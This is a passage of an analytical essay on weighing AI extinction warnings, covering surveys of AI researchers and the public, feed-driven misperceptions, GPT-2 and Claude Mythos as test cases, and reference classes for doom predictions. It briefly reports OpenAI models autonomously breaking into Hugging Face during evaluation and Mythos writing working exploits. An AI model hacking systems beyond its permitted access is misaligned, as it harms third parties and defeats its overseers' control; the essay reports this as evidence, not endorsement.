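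The likelihood ratio shows why this can be right. Suppose someone who checks reports accepts 90% of the sound ones and 45% of the faulty ones. Her acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 2:1, even though she did none of the research. Ten people like her would take a reader to 1,024:1 again, but only if their checks fail in different ways. If all ten check only whether the report comes from a good university, they will all pass the same bad reports, and the tenth acceptance will add nothing to the first. Wiblin admits he made roughly this mistake in 2025, when he took the 95% figure seriously because of the MIT label.

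Agreement among people who consulted the document is better evidence. Werbach, Zava and Wiblin all worked from the same text, and the later ones may have known of earlier criticisms, so they are not fully independent sources. But each could have found and reported a proper derivation of the 95%, and none did. The business-school researchers whose article appeared in INSEAD Knowledge had at least as much training for this as a blogger or a podcast host. They gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 survey responses.

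## What AI researchers and the public say when surveyed

A survey removes much of the copying that inflated the 95% figure. The people who run it choose whom to ask, put the same question to everyone and collect the answers privately, so respondents can't just repeat each other. Someone who wants to know what AI researchers think about extinction will usually learn more from a few thousand such answers than from any number of headlines.

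### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the best-known survey of this kind since 2016, questioning people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round, and the rest of its title sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, since its own 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. In October 2025 Grace was still describing the 2024 results as "coming soon", so the opinions were already old when readers first saw them.

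The 2023 round asked nearly the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the method. The team wrote to everyone from six leading venues whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 people, and offered a payment of around $50. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% responded.

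The main question on extinction asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half of the respondents received this question at random, and 1,321 people answered it. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. The other respondents got one of two variants of the question. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% across all the questions about outcomes as bad as extinction.

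AI Impacts reports that 68% of the researchers it surveyed thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, though nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About 70% of respondents wanted AI safety research to get higher priority. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

### Who answered, and what they know

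Since 85% of the researchers did not reply, the sample could easily be unrepresentative. Researchers who worry about AI may be keener to fill in a survey about its future. In an online discussion of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Paul Christiano considered how much this could matter. (Christiano helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, and he warns of catastrophe himself.) Take the roughly 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similar, and suppose that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the others. If p is the true share of worried researchers, then

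```
3p / (3p + (1 − p)) = 0.40,   so   p ≈ 0.18
```

Christiano rounded this to 20%. The correction would be large, but almost one researcher in five would still be that worried.

AI Impacts thinks the real bias is much smaller. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so the extinction questions did not drive many people away. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The most convincing evidence comes from respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Hardly any of them can have taken part because they were worried about AI, yet their median was also 5%.

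But if the median stays the same after removing everyone who has thought about the subject even moderately, such thinking can't have influenced it much. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. They may have learned something alarming, or people who were already alarmed may spend more time on the question. The survey data fit both explanations.

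It is also unclear how much publishing AI papers qualifies someone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. AI researchers surely know more than the public about the technical part of the question, such as whether anyone can reliably control a system built with current methods. But a good estimate also depends on predicting what companies, governments and armies would do, and on skill at turning vague judgments into probabilities. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Nobody can draw on a history of superintelligent systems the way a structural engineer can draw on the history of many bridges to estimate the chance that one will collapse.

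### How wording changes the answer

One of the two variants asked only about extinction or disempowerment that results from "human inability to control" advanced AI. That is one of several ways AI could lead to disaster, so it can't be more likely than AI-caused disaster in general. But the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted himself, and the gap may look larger than it is because most people answer in round numbers like 5 and 10. Still, two randomly chosen halves of a group with settled views should not produce such inconsistent medians. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, criticized the survey because its answers are inconsistent as probabilities.

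The forecasts about timing show a much bigger discrepancy. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first, yet respondents put it 69 years later. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from the 2022 round, so a result from 2024 is a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

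The format of the answer may matter even more. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Perhaps people who write "5%" often mean "unlikely". AI Impacts replies that this effect has been found only once, and that many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are strange ways to express a tiny number. That reply seems to support the claim that many researchers are seriously worried, but it gives little support to the 5% figure itself.

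Grace concedes that "disempowerment" covers many outcomes. Some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and anecdotally AI researchers seem more concerned about those. A headline about a 5% risk of extinction therefore overstates what they said.

### Other surveys of experts

A survey from University College London seems to show the opposite. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when researchers described their worries in their own words, existential risk did not make the top ten, and only 3% named it as their greatest worry. The survey, run by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues, had over 4,000 respondents but a response rate of only 4%. AI Impacts criticizes the low response rate and the exclusion of a fifth of the completed surveys.

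Even with perfect samples, though, both results could be true, because the London team asked what worried people most and AI Impacts asked how probable one particular outcome was. A researcher could put 10% on extinction some day and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three areas of risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power at 23.5%. People can quote either the 3% or the 38% to 51% to support opposite claims about whether experts are worried about extinction.

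The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a March 2025 report. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI, and 70% opposed halting research toward AGI until there was a way to fully control it. By contrast, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have changed in those twenty months, during which AI improved enormously. But the two figures don't measure that change, because different people answered and "slow or stop" is a much easier proposal to accept than a complete halt with a demanding condition for restarting.

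The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, people in industry and policy, economists and successful forecasters about AI every month (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave the panel three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. They asked each panelist what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after critics objected. The two can differ, because a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of his colleagues to call it rapid would answer 25%.

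### What the public says

In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published a comparison of 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts identified through AI conference programs. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Fifty-one percent of the public felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts. More than half of each group worried that the government would regulate AI too little. A person who follows mostly AI researchers will therefore think the public is much more optimistic about AI than it is.

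The public's mood had not improved by autumn 2026. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys. The percentages varied with the wording, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, so the direction of opinion is about as certain as polls can make it.

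Many people also say they fear that AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in September that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of this. In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Both polls asked about the end of humanity directly. As with the researchers, fewer people might mention it if a pollster asked an open-ended question about what concerned them.

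### A different everyone in each room

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 AI models AI Impacts' main extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked attendees of an event on AI existential risk at Harvard a slightly adapted version of the question.

| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
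| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Audience at Harvard, before the event | 50% (middle of the 40–60% range) | 50.5% |
| AI models at their default settings | 10% | 10.2% |

Some of the gap between the audience and the researchers may come from the two years of AI progress between the surveys, or from the changes to the question. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also points to self-selection, since people who fear that AI will end humanity have more reason to attend an event about it. Half the people in that room saw about even odds of extinction, but it would be a mistake to conclude that half the educated public does too. Asking several chatbots instead would also mislead. Their answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' did, but they learned from largely overlapping text, so their agreement is far from independent.

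In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026) describes two circles that are even further apart. In one, people take it for granted that superintelligence will arrive within a few years and discuss when. Wennerberg cites the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects an AI able to do the job of a researcher at an AI company sometime in 2027. He also cites the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who put the chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year at maybe 20%, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano, who also belongs to this circle, warned in September 2026 of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control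 in the very near term".

The other circle had gathered for a talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry. Wennerberg asked why activists against extinction risk and protesters against data centers had so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed at the question. He takes the laughter as a sign that the idea of an AI apocalypse is far from common ground there. He concludes that very few ordinary people outside a small community take the warnings seriously.

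The polls suggest that he is wrong about ordinary people, or at least about what they tell pollsters. They also suggest that the first circle is wrong if it assumes the field shares its estimates, since half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 5% or less, even with no deadline. People in both groups can make this mistake without being foolish or dishonest, because by "everyone" they mean the people present and the people they read.

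### How a feed miscounts people

Most people encounter these circles online, through contacts they chose and software that promotes posts likely to get a reaction. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts selected by Twitter's ranking algorithm for several hundred users with the newest posts from the accounts those users followed. Among political posts, 62% of those selected by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones.

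People who are unsure also post less. Imagine 1,000 people who follow AI (the numbers are invented). Fifty are sure that it will kill everyone, fifty are sure that it is all hype, and 900 don't know. If those who are sure post every day and the rest post once a month, the 100 who are sure write about 3,000 of the group's 3,900 monthly posts, or 77%. Real platforms are more lopsided. Pew found in 2021 that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of the posts. The typical respondent to the 2023 survey, who expected AI to go well but gave disaster a small but real chance, would almost never be seen in such a feed.

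Even without any ranking, the shape of a network can make a rare opinion look common. Kristina Lerman, Xiaoran Yan and Xin-Zeng Wu called this the majority illusion in a 2016 paper. Suppose ten people use a small network. Two of them, P and Q, think AI has stalled, and the other eight disagree. Each of the eight follows P, Q and one other person from the eight, so two of the three people they follow think AI has stalled.

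```
share of the network that thinks AI has stalled:    2 of 10  =  20%
share of the accounts each of the eight follows:    2 of 3   ≈  67%
```

Eight out of ten people see a majority for a view that only a fifth of the network holds, and each of them has counted correctly. This illusion occurs because P and Q have the most followers, so many people include those two when they count the views of the accounts they follow. Lerman and colleagues showed that the illusion is strongest when the people who hold an opinion are unusually well connected and when well-connected people link mostly to less connected ones. In a network of political blogs, an opinion held by 20% of the blogs could look like the majority view to more than half of them. Gary Marcus and Cal Newport were in something like the position of P and Q in August 2025, and prominent alarmists are in a similar position among their own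 readers.

Readers' own opinions can also distort their sense of what others think. People who hold an opinion or make a choice tend to give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who don't, which is called the false consensus effect. In 1977, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed guessed that 62% of students would agree, while those who refused guessed that 33% would.

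The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out that some of this is reasonable. A student who knows nothing about the other students, and considers every share agreeing from 0% to 100% equally likely, should treat his own choice as one randomly drawn answer. Bayes' rule then gives him an expected share of 2/3 if he agreed and 1/3 if he refused, close to what the students said. The error is to give one's own answer more weight than a stranger's, as participants did in 1994 experiments by Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement, even when they were shown the answers of randomly chosen strangers. A person with several hundred contacts who mostly agree with him compounds this error if he treats them as a random sample, because he picked them.

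### Bubbles and echo chambers

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two things that people usually lump together. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear certain voices, often by accident, while people in an echo chamber may hear those voices but have learned to distrust them. The remedies differ because a good argument from outside gives someone in a bubble new information, whereas someone in an echo chamber has been expecting the argument and can already explain it away.

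According to Wennerberg, Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that serves to hype AI companies' products. A reader who fully accepts this will dismiss the next warning as advertising, whatever reasons come with it. A reader who has decided that skeptics are protecting their status, as Kumar and colleagues suggest many of them are, can dismiss skeptics' arguments in the same way. Both readers have set the likelihood ratio for a whole class of speakers to 1, or even below 1, before hearing them. Some speakers deserve this, but readers should worry if they can't name anyone on the other side whose disagreement would count.

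Surveys can burst a bubble quite easily. A visitor to Marx's talk who had never met an AI researcher with serious worries could learn from AI Impacts that there are many. Inside an echo chamber the same survey would do little, since AI Impacts has links to the AI safety community and a distrustful reader could stop there. (Grace answers the suspicion about funders in the FAQ: funding for this sort of work has been easy to find, so she sees little incentive to please anyone.)

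### Experiments on feeds

Researchers have tested whether software is to blame for all this by changing what social media users see. For three months around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some of more than 40,000 consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes, knowledge and dislike of the other party did not detectably change. In the same period, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for a large group of Facebook users and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

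These are careful experiments with large samples, and they count against the idea that ranking quickly determines people's opinions. But Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to reduce misinformation, so the feed used for comparison differed somewhat from the usual one. Three months is also short compared with the years participants had already spent on the platform.

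Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts hostile to the other party up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days before the 2024 election. Feelings toward the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. In a 2023 experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 users to a ranked or chronological feed. Switching the ranking on moved some political opinions to the right within seven weeks, but switching it off did not move them back. The ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was switched off. That would explain why the Facebook experiments, which only switched the ranking off, found so little.

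None of these experiments measured beliefs about AI, and they mostly measured participants' own opinions rather than their beliefs about what other people think. A feed could leave someone's opinions unchanged and still give him a badly wrong idea of how many people hold each view. Most of the measured effects are small, which is a reason for caution in explaining an opponent's view of AI as a product of his feed.

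### From opinion to truth

Surveys can directly settle disputes about what people think. The claim that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction is false, even under Christiano's harsh assumption about who responds. Grace considers refuting that claim one of the survey's main uses, because people had often treated researchers' supposed calm as a reason for everyone else to relax. The claim that researchers agree AI will probably kill everyone is also false.

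These answers are evidence about how dangerous AI actually is only to the extent that researchers would have answered differently if the danger were different. Grace herself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. Because the answers range from 0% to 70%, she notes, individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average, though the group as a whole could still be more accurate.

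Averaging the researchers' answers helps less if their errors share a cause, and some surely do. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad name for promising too much, left academic researchers wary of predictions. That would push many answers in the same direction. Even if the correlation between errors were only 0.1, the 1,321 answers to the main question would be about as informative as ten independent ones. Asking another 10,000 researchers would therefore measure the field's opinion more precisely but add almost no information about the danger itself.

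## GPT-2 and the argument from past false alarms

If counting opinions can't settle a question, a reader can look at who has been wrong before. Critics of warnings about AI usually cite GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as a false alarm. As they tend to tell it, OpenAI declared the model too dangerous to release, released it a few months later anyway, and nothing bad happened.

### What OpenAI said in 2019

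OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word from the text of 8 million web pages, and it could continue an opening for a page or more. On topics common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, it wrote something reasonable about half the time. It also sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI released a technical paper and a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset.

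The announcement listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, spam and phishing. It did not mention extinction or loss of control. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing. It hoped to limit who did so at first and to give the field time to discuss when to publish such models.

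The phrase "too dangerous to release" isn't in OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish the model, mentions it in connection with a flurry of media coverage. But the digital rights group EFF legitimately objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. Outsiders could read samples OpenAI had picked by hand but could not test the full model.

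In May, OpenAI switched to a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions and giving selected partners early access to the biggest ones. It released the full model in November and reported what it had learned. People surveyed by a Cornell University team gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the next size down. A center that studies extremism showed that it could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

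According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, by August OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, some of which also chose a staged release. OpenAI also noted that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model of its own. So others shared OpenAI's caution, though the number of copies suggests that holding the model back could have only a limited effect.

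This was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. OpenAI can't plausibly argue that withholding the model prevented the harm, since anyone could download the full version from November on and no wave of misuse followed. But it was an early warning about the technology. By May 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than 1,200 unreliable sites filled with AI-generated articles. OpenAI deserves only partial credit for naming that problem in advance, because the model it withheld didn't cause it.

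### The comparison with Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organizations so they could find and fix security flaws in software. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* noted that no major developer had judged a model too dangerous for the public since GPT-2.

Two months later Anthropic released the model to the public with added guardrails, and Gary Marcus compared the episode to GPT-2 in 2019. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he described the pattern as "Scare, hype, release". Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. His comparison is better than most because it involves some of the same people and not just the same camp, but GPT-2 is only one entry in their track record.

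The public release is weaker evidence than Marcus suggests. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reported in April that Anthropic planned to test safeguards on a less risky model and then make models like Mythos broadly available. A sincerely worried company would have followed this plan, and so would one that wanted publicity, so the release is about equally likely in either case. The speed might count slightly against Anthropic, since two months is not long to make a dangerous product safe.

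Anthropic also offered far more evidence of danger than OpenAI did in 2019. According to The Decoder, Mythos found a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in), while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. According to Scientific American, the UK's AI Security Institute, which had early access, found that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking tasks that no model could do before April 2025.

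There were good reasons to discount some of this. The institute's test networks had almost no working defenses, unlike most real ones. Outsiders mostly had to take Anthropic's word for the flaws it reported, because 99% of them were still unpatched and it had disclosed only a fraction. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport pointed out that Anthropic's previous model had already found over 500 serious flaws, and he saw Mythos as incremental progress.

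Newport also cited Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and the security expert Stanislav Fort, who had each reported that small, cheap models could find many of the same flaws. A reader commented that Delangue was only passing on Fort's experiment, so Newport had counted one result twice. The small models also had a much easier task than Mythos. Fort's team gave them the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints, whereas Mythos had to find it in a large program full of dead ends.

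In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face on their own while OpenAI was evaluating them. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, reports that one of them was unreleased. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) quotes Delangue calling the hack "very weird and unprecedented". Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already given reason to expect that frontier models could do this. GPT-2 never did anything comparable. The hack is good evidence that the concern about hacking ability was justified, but it gives little support to limited release as a remedy, because the models did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them.

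In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies doubted that their strongest internal models could ever be released safely. She had spoken to more than two dozen people, which is a lot for this kind of story. But outsiders can't test the models or tell how independently her sources formed their views, so this testimony is harder for them to check than most of what Anthropic published about Mythos.

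Critics have also found a precedent older than GPT-2. *Before Mythos There Was SATAN* (Maier, 2026) discusses an essay by Louis Anslow about SATAN, a program released in April 1995 that scanned networks for known weaknesses. The press treated it as the end of the online world. Mythos resembles SATAN, but it found new weaknesses and wrote the code to exploit them.

### Seventy years of failed prophecies

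The broader argument is that people have repeatedly predicted catastrophe and have nearly always been wrong. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, supports it with predictions by distinguished thinkers. Shortly after the Second World War, the writer H. G. Wells announced that the end of everything we call life was "close at hand and cannot be evaded". The historian Arnold Toynbee thought that wars were getting more intense and had not yet peaked. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, one of the most influential political scientists of his time, wrote that the world was heading inescapably toward a nuclear war. The Cold War ended within about a decade, with almost no fighting.

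Mueller's examples are strong because the people in them knew their subjects, and the weapons they feared existed in the thousands. If such experts could be so sure and still so wrong, perhaps people worry about the end of the world for reasons other than evidence, and move that worry from one threat to the next. Mueller traces it from nuclear war to Japan, China, terrorism and now AI.

In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) thinks modern predictions of doom are persuasive because charts and simulations give them an illusory objectivity. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* then gave similar fears the authority of a computer simulation. Both relied on exponential growth, as do many forecasts about AI.

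Recht also questions how impressed we should be by what AI forecasters have got right. He argues that scenarios such as *AI 2027* draw on what engineers and executives say they plan to build, and that companies are now spending trillions of dollars to carry out those plans. He calls the scenarios "design documents, not forecasts". If a forecaster correctly predicts that companies will build what they said they would, that success is little evidence about whether the result will kill anyone. But Recht's argument also makes the predictions of capability more credible, since the companies have the money and have been delivering on their plans.

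Recht places climate activism in the same lineage, though more sympathetically, but it fits his argument less well. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with observed temperatures, and 14 were once the researchers corrected for differences between the expected and actual drivers of warming, such as emissions. Alarming computer forecasts can be accurate, so it matters which model produced them and how accurate that model has been.

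Mueller's list has its own problems. He collected failed warnings, and he includes some made after 1918 that another war would wipe out European civilization. Those warnings were wrong about chemical weapons and the end of civilization, but the next war did kill tens of millions in Europe. He also approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial saying that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If restraint saved us, some of the alarmists were describing a real danger, and their warnings may have contributed to the restraint.

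### The coffee argument

In its shortest form, the argument is that people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be fine, and so AI will be fine too. The same argument can be made with railways, electricity or video games. Put this simply, it would convince few people, but intelligent people often say something close to it.

Anyone who looks for a warning that came to nothing will find one, whether or not AI is dangerous, so a single example has a likelihood ratio of 1. It is just as easy to find warnings that people should have taken more seriously, such as those about tobacco and leaded gasoline.

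Some alarmists make the same mistake in reverse. They point out that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good answer to someone who is absolutely certain that superintelligence is impossible. Few people are that certain, and the story should not change anyone else's mind much.

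Perhaps the speaker means the example to remind people of many other panics. A long list of them would be evidence if somebody had compiled it fairly. To use it against AI warnings, one would have to show that needless panics outnumber neglected dangers among comparable warnings. It is not obvious how to count either group, since historians remember dramatic cases better than dull ones.

Some defenders of past alarmists argue that many of the warnings people now laugh at came true. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who feared that writing would weaken people's memories, and hardly anyone today can recite a long poem. Charles II of England tried to close the coffeehouses in 1675 because people were spreading sedition there, and people did later organize politically in them. In this view, later generations stopped caring about what the alarmists wanted to protect.

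This usefully corrects the idea that past alarmists were always fools, but it counts warnings as correct too easily. American campaigners in the 1980s warned that the game *Dungeons & Dragons* would draw children into Satanism. Satanism remains tiny, but millions of people now happily play as orcs and demons, which those campaigners might well have disliked. If a critic can replace a failed prediction with a vaguer one that came true, almost no warning can fail. A fair score has to use the original claim. Even a perfect record of warnings about manners and memory would be little evidence about extinction, which does not depend on what later generations value.

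### Choosing the comparison

A reference class is the set of past cases someone compares a new case to, and the base rate is how often the feared outcome happened in that set. Warnings about AI belong to many reference classes with very different base rates.

| Reference class | Examples | How the warnings turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the world will end by a certain date | many religious prophecies | all past dates failed |
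| Fears about new habits and entertainments | coffee, *Dungeons & Dragons* | often exaggerated, sometimes partly right |
| Dangers that many relevant experts warned about | the ozone hole, climate change, nuclear war | often real, with the worst avoided so far |
| AI companies withholding a model | GPT-2, Mythos | little misuse of GPT-2, stronger evidence for Mythos |

*Memetic Judo #1*, an online guide to answering the "doomsday prophet" objection, argues that the right comparison is with past warnings backed by many experts. It lists overpopulation, the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war. Will Petillo, who wrote that part, counts overpopulation as a false alarm and the other three as real dangers. He admits that he worked from memory and that the judgments are subjective. Four cases are too few to give a reliable base rate, and it's doubtful that all three of the real dangers threaten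 human existence. Ozone loss would have caused a great many cancers and damaged crops, but it probably would not have killed everyone.

The conclusion depends mostly on which reference class is chosen. A skeptic who starts from religious prophecies and an alarmist who starts from the ozone hole can both calculate correctly and still disagree completely. It makes sense to try several classes and see how much the answer changes. If it changes a lot, as it does here, the base rate should carry little weight compared with evidence about AI itself.

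The record of extinction is also biased, because people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived. Suppose humanity had faced three dangers, each with a 50% chance of killing everyone. It would have survived all three only one time in eight, yet anyone alive afterwards to check the record would find no extinctions. Because of this survivorship bias, our survival is much weaker evidence about past risks than it seems.

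Survivorship bias hides only disasters that leave nobody to record them, so it cannot explain away failed predictions of famine, recession or a large war. There is also some evidence of how close the world came to nuclear war. In September 1983, four years after Morgenthau's prediction, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Morgenthau was wrong that nuclear war was unavoidable, but he might have been right that it was likely.

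### Disasters that people prevented

A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production had kept growing and found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. Someone who judged the original warning only by what happened would call it an exaggeration.

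It is harder to judge whether Y2K was a false alarm. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Many people concluded that the panic had been foolish, while many programmers thought they had prevented a disaster and got no thanks for it.

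There is evidence both that the Y2K repairs prevented harm and that much of the spending was unnecessary. Countries such as Italy did much less than the United States and had few serious problems, which suggests that a cheaper effort would have been enough. But those countries may have relied less on old software, and they benefited from repairs that software makers had already paid for. The bug could also cause harm where nobody had fixed it. A hospital computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Predictions of planes falling from the sky would probably have been far too pessimistic even without the expensive repairs, though nobody can be sure by how much.

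Alarmists who say a predicted disaster was prevented need to explain what people did and why it would have worked, and ideally show what happened where people did not do it. Otherwise they could excuse every failed prediction this way. The claims about ozone and Y2K meet this standard at least in part, but the claim about GPT-2 does not. Y2K was also an easier problem than AI, because engineers knew what was wrong and could set a computer's clock forward to see what broke.

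### An archive with no successes in it

Track records should correct for this picking of examples. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) collects dated forecasts about AI going back to 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. Other entries include Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, and Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after.

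The archive sorts entries into two groups, open and falsified. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 case for superhuman AI by 2033 is open, and if it proves right, the archive has no category for it. So nobody can work out a failure rate from the list, however long it gets. Fifty failed predictions might be 50 out of 60 or 50 out of 5,000. A list of only the warnings that came true would have the same fault.

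Most of the older entries are optimistic predictions rather than warnings. They come largely from researchers and businessmen who were excited about what they were building, so they are evidence that people in AI tend to promise too much too soon. That matters when one of them predicts a date, but much less when the question is whether a capable system would be dangerous. Calls for regulation don't belong on such a list either, unless they came with a prediction, because someone who wants tests for every model above a certain size may think that each one is probably safe.

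### Warnings about a rising dose

*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, is about this kind of warning. A doctor tells a patient not to take 100 mg of an untested drug because it might be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. By now he thinks the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies. Every warning before the last was a false alarm, but each was reasonable because the doctor knew only that some dose would be toxic.

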